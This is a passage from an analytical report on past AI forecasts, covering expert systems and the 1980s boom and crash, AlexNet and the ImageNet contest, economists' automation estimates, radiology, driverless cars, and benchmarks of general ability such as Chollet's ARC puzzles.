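- A: If the organism is rod-shaped, is Gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and grows without oxygen, it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
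- B: If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.7).
- C: If the patient has recently had bowel surgery, the organism entered through the gut (0.8).

Suppose the goal is to decide whether the organism is *Bacteroides*. The program works backwards:

1. It looks for rules with this conclusion and finds A and B.
2. The laboratory results satisfy every condition of A, which gives a certainty of 0.6.
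3. For B, the record shows a sterile sample but not how the organism entered the body. The program makes this a new goal and finds C.
4. It asks the doctor whether the patient has recently had bowel surgery. The doctor types "yes", so the program gives entry through the gut a certainty of 0.8.
5. Rule B now contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
6. The program combines the two pieces of evidence by letting the second remove part of the remaining doubt: 0.6 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.82.

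Like MYCIN, the Logic Theorist worked backwards from a goal, but only a few of MYCIN's rules apply at each step, so there is little to search. If the doctor asks the reason for a question about surgery, the program can show the rule it is using. In an evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommended treatments acceptable, slightly more than for any of the Stanford doctors in the comparison. Yet no hospital adopted it for routine use, partly because doctors had to spend a long time typing in answers.

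### R1 and the boom

Other expert systems did go into commercial use. R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, took a customer's order for a computer and worked out which parts it needed and how they fitted together. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, though others put the figure at about $25 million. Even at the lower estimate, R1 paid for itself and replaced skilled work on a large scale, which hardly any program had done in the 1960s.

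But R1 seems to have been exceptional. According to the same account, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, saving about $10 million a year. If the systems in use produced all of those savings, they averaged about $100,000 each, before any costs the estimate left out. The AI industry still grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and nearly every large American company had its own AI group.

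In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason, converse and translate. Its engineers relied on both speed and knowledge, and aimed for machines that could make at least 100 million logical inferences a second, about a thousand times as many as existing ones. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, and the British one restored much of the funding lost after the Lighthill report.

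The forecasts of this period were narrower than those of the 1960s. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about useful products for particular jobs. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from trends in computing power, and two were Moravec's. Because so few people had forecast human-level AI, the disappointment that followed is weaker evidence about such forecasts than people often assume.

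### Brittleness, upkeep and the crash

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases slightly outside those their designers had in mind. In an example McCarthy gave in the early 1980s, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The antibiotic would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die from loss of fluid long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rules about what happens to a patient over time. Any doctor would know how quickly cholera kills, but an interviewer might never think to ask about it.

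Mitchell attributes the brittleness of expert systems to missing common sense. Specialists use it without noticing, so it never gets into the rules. Dreyfus had made much the same point in his discussion of fringe consciousness, and this brittleness is probably the best evidence that he was right about symbolic programs.

The rules also went out of date. By 1987 R1 had about 6,200 of them, and about half changed every year, or about 12 every working day, largely because Digital kept introducing new products. A new rule could also interfere with old ones. A program for a stable subject would need less work, but few businesses go long without changing.

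The crash began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Many expert systems ran on these expensive computers, which were built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, but cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software. The collapse is weak evidence against expert systems themselves, but many customers also found that their programs were too narrow, or too expensive to maintain, to be worth the money. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s after spending about $400 million. It had produced working parallel computers but no machine that could hold a conversation. Rule-based software survived in routine jobs like checking loan applications.

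Feigenbaum was right that knowledge makes a large difference, since R1 and DENDRAL did things that GPS never could. He was too hopeful about getting it by interviewing people, because the programs needed knowledge that people have but cannot easily write down. If missing rules had been the only problem, adding more should have gradually produced broader programs. Yet R1 remained a program for configuring computers, and Cyc, with its millions of rules about everyday life, has not come close to human-level AI.

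### The wrong kind of machine

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested another approach in the same 1961 discussion as Minsky. He noted that a computer can in principle imitate any other machine, including a brain if a brain is a machine. But he added that the imitation is usually much slower than the original, and that someone has to describe exactly what the computer should imitate.

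Shannon pointed out that computers mostly did one small operation at a time and could fail because of one wrong connection, while many brain cells are active at once and the brain keeps working when some are damaged. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. It would naturally work in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

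This is a fair description of a neural network, in which a single adjustable value usually has no meaning of its own. But such networks are programs that run on digital computers. Cheap computing dealt with Shannon's first catch. Training got around his second, because a programmer can supply labelled photographs of cats without describing how to recognise one.

Shannon saw promise in imitating nerve cells, but in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from it and instead expected remarkable advances from rules of thumb within ten or twenty years. Muehlhauser presents him as cautious, but Mitchell quotes a 1961 statement in which he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

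In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a choice between two research traditions. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model and used statistics. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the machine learning specialist Richard Sutton attributes the second tradition's eventual success to the falling cost of computing. He argues that researchers usually work as though the computing available to them will stay the same, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program over the length of one project. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it do better. His main examples are search and learning.

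His argument fits R1, which was useful within a few years and then needed constant work. It also reconciles Moravec with McCarthy. More computing power was necessary, but it helped only once researchers had a method that kept improving as they added more of it. The symbolic programs had no such method for language or vision.

But Sutton's lesson is much easier to apply in hindsight. Someone who believed it in 1965 might have backed the perceptron and waited almost fifty years for neural networks to work well. The lesson also understates how much people contributed to the methods that succeeded. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled, and researchers later designed networks that matched its performance with far less computing.

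### Incentives to exaggerate

By the 1980s some researchers were blaming their own profession. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that romantic expectations would again lead to disappointment. Two years later Drew McDermott of Yale (no relation to R1's author) opened a panel of senior researchers by warning of an "AI winter". In a passage Mitchell quotes, he imagined funding collapsing within five years, every start-up failing and scientists hurriedly renaming their projects. A winter set in about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

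Incentives can explain why forecasts were bold, but not why the programs failed. Incentives probably also affected which forecasts people heard. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of the expected pace of progress, so the record mostly shows the views of people who wanted to make predictions.

It is harder to show that the optimists did not believe what they said. Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping quiet while their chess program lost to a ten-year-old. Papert called the charge outrageous and described Simon's papers as models of self-criticism. Dreyfus himself relied on a 1962 paper in which Newell admitted that most of the problems in organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. People who wanted only to protect their funding would have had little reason to publish that.

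### Moravec's paradox and Mitchell's four fallacies

The expert systems also illustrated what people now call Moravec's paradox. Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. MYCIN could advise on treating meningitis, but its program did not include the fact that death is permanent.

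Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Seeing and moving have developed over about a billion years, so they are highly refined and feel effortless, while deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. This is plausible, but the paradox has exceptions. Adding two small numbers is easy for people and machines, and proving a deep new theorem was long hard for both. Such cases get less attention because they are unsurprising.

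Mitchell treats the paradox as one of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and later systems have affected them differently:

- **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** This is the first-step fallacy. Deep Blue is still a good example, since its methods led to little beyond chess. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of 2020 that Mitchell also cites, now looks like a poor one. Larger models of the same kind, with further training, went on to handle many more kinds of work. So a narrow-looking task, predicting text, did lead to broader ability, although its early success could not have guaranteed this.
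- **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Language models now converse fluently, which puts that example in doubt. The warning has held up better for physical skills like housework.
- **The lure of wishful mnemonics.** Drew McDermott used this phrase in 1976 for names that assume what a researcher has to prove, such as calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies the point to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", which may test much less than that. Better systems cannot refute this, because it is a warning about how people describe results.
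- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from a body. Language models have put this in the most doubt, because they do a good deal of intellectual work without one. A defender could reply that they learned from text by people with bodies, but that concedes that the machine itself may not need one.

### What someone could have known in 1965

The evidence for rapid progress was visibly weak at the time. Dreyfus worked almost entirely from published papers, many by the optimists. Bar-Hillel had explained in 1960 why translation needs knowledge of the world. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, had written that until programs could perceive patterns, success in problem solving would remain a set of "isolated technical triumphs". A careful reader could therefore have known that the programs lacked knowledge and that their programmers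 had done much of the thinking in advance.

People did not have to be experts to be sceptical. In the 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, admitted that he was no specialist in computers. When Minsky bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimism after less than 15 hours of study, but that after more than 40 his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He acknowledges that he reads Dreyfus with hindsight.

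Other parts of the explanation needed later evidence. In 1965 nobody could calculate how much computing vision would take, because nobody had a working method to measure. Shannon could suspect that a different kind of machine was necessary, but he could not foresee that a digital computer would be able to simulate it cheaply. The limits of hand-written knowledge became clear only after companies had paid for thousands of rules and then for people to maintain them. A good sceptic in 1965 could have said that Simon's twenty-year forecast had little support, but could not have justified a better date.

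## Image recognition arrives and the jobs remain, 2012 to 2019

In 2012, 46 years after MIT's summer vision project, a program identified objects in ordinary photographs far more accurately than any earlier program. Confident forecasts about jobs soon followed. Unlike those of the 1960s, they were based on a capability that partly existed, but people still do most of the work the forecasters expected machines to take over.

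### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet contest tested each program on photographs that were not in its training set. Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things, so the contest allowed five guesses. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a program that guessed both was right. The error rate was the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

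Before 2012 the best programs measured each picture with features that people had designed. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes several combinations, and a typical one worked like this:

1. A method called SIFT divided small patches of the picture into 16 cells and recorded how strongly the brightness changed in each of eight directions, which gave 128 numbers per patch.
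2. A second method, the Fisher vector, compared the patches with typical ones and summarised the differences in one long list of numbers.
3. A classifier learned how much weight each number deserved for each category.

Only the last step used the labels. If the first two steps threw away information that distinguished a wolf from a husky, the classifier could not get it back.

The winning network, AlexNet, learned all the steps together, starting from the red, green and blue values of each pixel. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 650,000 artificial neurons. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up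 the results. If the weights are −1 on the left of the grid and +1 on the right, the total is high wherever dark changes to light from left to right, so the grid detects vertical edges.

AlexNet's first layer had 96 grids of weights, each covering 11 by 11 points in three colours, for 363 weights per grid. Training determined all the weights, and many of the grids became edge detectors much like the ones people had designed by hand. The bigger gain probably came from the later layers, which combined edges into textures and parts of objects, because nobody had found good features for these by hand. Back-propagation also adjusted the early layers to suit the later ones. This partly answered Minsky and Papert's complaint that the first steps of a vision program need information from the last, although AlexNet used that information only during training.

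AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 per cent in 2012, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, so it made 37 per cent fewer errors. The 15 per cent usually quoted is for a version trained on extra pictures. The best hand-designed entries had error rates of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, so that approach had nearly stopped improving. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that AlexNet was the only deep-learning entry in 2012 and that there were none in 2010 or 2011. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used the same kind of network.

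The winning error rate fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's rate at about 5 per cent, which is why people called the 2015 result superhuman. But that figure comes mainly from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures, using categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog. The test pictures also came from the same sources as the training pictures. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, and the accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Later networks recovered much of the loss, but people who used the contest results to make forecasts in 2016 relied on a favourable test.

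### The routine-task model

Many economists had expected computers to remain unable to do tasks like image recognition. The standard account of how computers affect work came from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and communicating | Calculation, record-keeping | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people |
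| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Driving a truck, cleaning |

They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make them more productive in non-routine thinking. They expected little effect of either kind on non-routine manual work. Their model of an economy's output Q was

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

where R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital, measured by the routine labour it can replace. Because R and C are simply added, employers will not pay routine workers more than the price of a computer that does the same work. As computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls and employers use more computing, which makes each hour of non-routine work more valuable. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that the model could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

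The model explained past automation well but was less reliable as a forecast, because it assumed that programmers could automate only what people could explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had written that "we can know more than we can tell", and Autor later called the resulting obstacle Polanyi's paradox. The builders of expert systems had already run into it when they interviewed specialists. Driving became the stock example. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane described a left turn across oncoming traffic and found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that a driver follows.

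### Machines that do not copy people

*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018) lists tasks that these economists thought were safe from automation but that machines soon performed. A kind of driverless car appeared in 2005, two years after the original paper. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn wrote that machines could not readily take orders in restaurants, and later that year two American chains announced 100,000 tablets that customers would use to order and pay.

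These examples are weaker than they look. The cars of 2005 crossed a desert course with no ordinary traffic, a much easier task than Levy and Murnane's left turn, and Susskind acknowledges in a footnote that their autonomy was low. The tablets let customers enter their own orders, which removed part of the waiter's job without reproducing the skill. That still matters for employment, but it is weak evidence of what machines can understand.

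Autor had revised his view to say that machine learning infers the unspoken rules people follow. Susskind's main argument in reply was that the machine's rules may not resemble human ones at all. A Stanford program trained on 129,450 images matched dermatologists at recognising skin cancer in photographs, and the patterns it found need not be the ones a doctor uses. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its winning moves, on the fifth line from the edge, broke a rule that experts had long accepted.

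Autor's description fits part of AlphaGo's training, which used 30 million moves from expert games, but it does not fit AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing itself. Susskind is therefore right that being unable to explain a skill is no longer a firm barrier to automating it. For the same reason, Dreyfus's list of human abilities that cannot be written down is not a reliable guide to what machines can do.

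Susskind proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can find a routine that lets a machine perform it, even if people do it differently. This corrects the old model but is much less useful for prediction, because it is hard to tell which tasks are routinisable before a machine does them. Learning different rules from people can also make a machine's scores misleading. This happened with the pneumonia networks that could identify the hospital from an X-ray, which had learned a rule that no radiologist would use.

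### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three designers, advised that people stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no objection from the other AI researchers on stage, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio.

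Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The two need different evidence because the prediction was about capability, while the advice also assumed that hospitals would no longer want to hire radiologists. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022 and found plenty of work.

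Both of Hinton's dates have now passed. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* says he was right that doctors would have a machine colleague that equals or beats them. That is true for some kinds of scan, but too generous for the job as a whole. According to Works in Progress, most products look for one finding in one type of image, and about 60 per cent of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which cover only a minority of US scans. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 he had meant only image analysis. His prediction can be read that way, but that reading doesn't fit his advice to stop training radiologists.

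Demand for radiologists is still strong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open positions in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Eadicicco reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. The people who operate the scanners are scarce too. Jones and his co-author cite an estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size.

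Some hospital managers think AI is ready to replace radiologists and regulation is the obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. The article disputes this. Europe may test Katz's claim. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that in September 2026 the company Vara gained certification for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist looking at them. Blake's account comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation. If it is correct, software is allowed to do the first reading, which the Swedish screening trial left to a person.

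### Driverless cars by 2020

The forecasts about driverless cars came mostly from companies that hoped to sell them. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by the same year. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

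All of these forecasts were wrong about scale, but cars could drive themselves within a mapped area with good weather at about the promised time. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, opened a ride service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. Ford gave up its effort in 2022, when it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

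By January 2026 driverless cars were on the roads in various parts of the world, according to Susskind. Waymo counted more than 14 million trips in a handful of American cities in 2025, and Baidu ran a large service in China. By comparison, Uber handled more than 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in that result, but it publishes the underlying crash data.

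Machines can now drive in some cities, but driving is still a reasonable example of slow task automation, because each new city requires testing, permits and vehicles, and most professional drivers work in places where no driverless service operates.

### The 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They reached the number in four steps:

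1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations and labelled each 1 or 0, according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks if enough data were available.
2. They took nine scores for each of 702 occupations from a US government database, covering things like finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.
3. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels. It gave occupations with similar scores similar probabilities, and they used it to rate all 702.
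4. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 0.7.

The last step makes the total sensitive to the cut-off. Heavy-truck drivers, at 0.79, all counted towards the 47 per cent, while city and intercity bus drivers, at 0.67, did not count at all. The probabilities are also easy to misread, because the model learned from the experts' labels. A probability of 0.79 estimates how likely the experts were to call the occupation automatable. When Frey and Osborne hid some of the labels, the model predicted them well, with an AUC of about 0.9. That shows the experts' opinions followed a pattern, but not that they were right. One odd result was a probability of 0.98 for fashion models.

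Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of workers were in occupations that were potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace. In this report's terms they made a claim about capability, which many newspapers reported as one about displacement. They gave physicians and surgeons a probability of only 0.004 of being automatable, so two of the best-known forecasts of the decade disagreed about doctors.

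In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn tried to improve Frey and Osborne's estimate by using a survey of what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often have different tasks. They put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9 per cent. A 2018 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found 14 per cent across 32 countries. Both studies, though often cited as corrections, still relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements about which occupations machines could do, so describing each worker's tasks better would not fix any mistakes in those judgements about the technology.

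An OECD study published in 2021 found that employment across 21 countries grew between 2012 and 2019 by about 6 per cent in the occupations at highest risk of automation and 18 per cent in those at lowest risk. The risk ranking therefore contained some information, though other trends could also explain the difference. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 0.94 probability of automation in 2013, but their jobs in the United States grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. The prediction about what machines would be capable of has not yet failed, because its twenty-year horizon runs to 2033. Since 2022, language models have also changed which occupations are at risk, adding some that were rated as safe in 2013.

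### Why use lags behind capability

A rare hazard that one driver may not meet for years comes up every week in a fleet of thousands of cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that some cars stood still in the road, and the company suspended the service.

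Rare events also make safety slow to prove. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a car is no worse, a company would need a fleet to drive without a death for

n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that 100 driverless cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12½ years to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, even with no fatal crashes. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles only in 2025. Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence on them arrived first.

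Most diseases are uncommon, as Knowable Magazine points out, so even an accurate program can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a program finds 95 per cent of cases and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy people. In 100,000 scans it finds 95 of the 100 cases but also flags 4,995 healthy people. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real, and somebody has to check every one. A radiologist in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says that software often mistakes a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, and that for now AI makes more work than it saves.

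Keeping a person in charge is the usual safeguard against rare errors, but people do not always catch them. Works in Progress describes a 2004 trial in which specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear.

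Payment rules also keep a person involved, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A company that retrains its program needs new approval, so products fall behind the technology. Even so, GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 331 US authorisations of medical AI devices in 2025, against an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. But most radiology products only assist a doctor. The regulator, the FDA (2026), was still asking for comments in August on how to test devices built on newer generative models, and one idea was to assess their competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors.

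Automation has gone much further where mistakes do little harm and the work requires no licence. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94 per cent of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

**Jobs made of many tasks.** Suppose a machine completely takes over tasks that fill 40 per cent of a worker's time. A piece of work that used to take an hour now takes 36 minutes, so output per worker rises by a factor of at most

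1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

This is a ceiling because the other tasks take as long as before. If the worker must spend six minutes checking the machine, the factor falls to 60/42, or about 1.43. If the machine only doubles the speed of the 40 per cent, the factor is 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. The ceiling rises steeply as fewer tasks remain, to 10 when machines do 90 per cent of the work and 100 when they do 99 per cent. Slow early gains are therefore poor evidence about later ones. Driving makes up most of a taxi driver's job, so this effect protects taxi drivers much less than radiologists.

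As in the 1960s, higher output per worker need not reduce employment if demand grows enough. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a hospital in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27 per cent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more on CT scans. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, partly because faster results made doctors more willing to order scans.

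The number of radiologists has grown, and the main reason they kept their jobs seems to be that software has not yet taken over most of the reading of scans. Rising demand alone would probably not have protected them if it had. If radiologists spend 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, as the three-hospital study found, fully automating that task would leave 64 per cent of the work per scan. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25 per cent rise in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. If that is the total number of cases, hospitals would need 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8 times as many radiologists, a cut of 20 per cent. If it is the number per radiologist, the total grew by about a third and the cut would be about 14 per cent. The cut would be larger for radiologists who mostly read scans.

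## Tests of general ability in present systems

Unlike AlexNet and most radiology programs, language models are supposed to be general, as the General Problem Solver was. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means human-level AI. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs some of the best-known tests of progress towards AGI, tested Astra and declined to call it AGI.

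They disagree partly because "general" has several meanings. It can mean that a system does many tasks without being reprogrammed for each, solves problems unlike those its developers prepared it for, or learns new tasks from little experience. A machine could do one of these without the others, and some of the old programs did weak versions of them.

### One system, many tasks

GPS would have passed a loose test of breadth, because it applied one procedure to eleven kinds of task. In a way, MYCIN would have passed too. In the late 1970s Stanford researchers removed its medical rules and kept the software for applying rules, which they called EMYCIN. Other teams then added rules about lung disease and structural engineering.

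But somebody had to prepare each program, by describing the puzzle for GPS or interviewing specialists for EMYCIN. A stricter test is whether a person can describe a new task in ordinary language and get a useful result with no new code, rules or training. Among the old programs, only SHRDLU came close, and it could only handle tasks involving blocks.

Language models pass the stricter test easily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model filling in a tax form, formatting a legal document and checking a website for faults. The model also scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of jobs in ordinary desktop software. Companies choose their own demonstrations, but hundreds of millions of people also bring all kinds of requests to such models. No program of the 1960s or 1980s could have handled that mixture, which is strong evidence that present systems handle a wider range of tasks than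 the old ones did.

The breadth might still be a very large collection of narrow skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that today's models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and a program can check the answers, as in coding. If so, each new field requires money and data, much as each new expert system required interviews with experts. This matters more for a theory of intelligence than for a forecast about work, because a skill that took enormous amounts of training data can replace a worker just as well as one learned in an afternoon. But it does affect how quickly machines can enter new fields and how they cope with cases outside their training.

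### A profile of abilities

One way to measure breadth is to borrow from the tests psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring covers ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

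| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPS would have earned a point or two for reasoning and almost nothing else, and MYCIN might have earned a little for knowledge. The profile therefore clearly separates present systems from the old ones. Extending the trend would be risky, however, because the total rose by 30 points while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Training fixes a language model's weights, and after that the model usually keeps new information only in notes or in the text it is processing.

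*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because a severe weakness in one human ability usually impairs the others. GPT-5's ordinary average is 5.7 out of 10, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one score is 0. A 0 seems too harsh. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still reason and hold a conversation, and nobody would have rated his general intelligence at zero. But he could not have held most jobs, so the gap is serious for automation.

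Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out physical skills and do not claim that their score predicts automation. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the individual numbers are out of date.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that tests of skill missed the point. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also serve for other things, so chess is some evidence of a person's general intelligence. A chess program may have no such abilities. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

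intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of: generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has built in, and experience is what it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond both. If two machines learn to play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which makes it precise but impossible to calculate exactly.

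Chollet also thinks a test should count only problems that were new to both the program and its developer, since a developer may have already solved a problem that the program has never met. His example is Thomas Evans's program for IQ-test analogies. He thinks Evans had solved the problems in the abstract and written down the solution, so it was Evans who passed the test.

François Chollet sorts systems by how well they deal with novelty. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions does not generalise at all. One that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a test credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, would generalise broadly. People generalise further, because they can take up entirely new kinds of task.

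Chollet puts symbolic AI mostly at the bottom of his scale, which is slightly unfair. The Logic Theorist found a proof that its creators did not have, and in 1970 Patrick Winston wrote a program at MIT that learned what an arch was from a handful of examples and near misses. But Winston's program worked only on blocks, and he supplied the relations it could notice, such as "supports" and "touches". Learning from few examples is therefore not new, so a useful test has to use problems that nobody has prepared the machine for.

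*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet himself accepts that measuring skill alone is enough when the specified task is all that anyone wants done.

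### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Solving the puzzles requires no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

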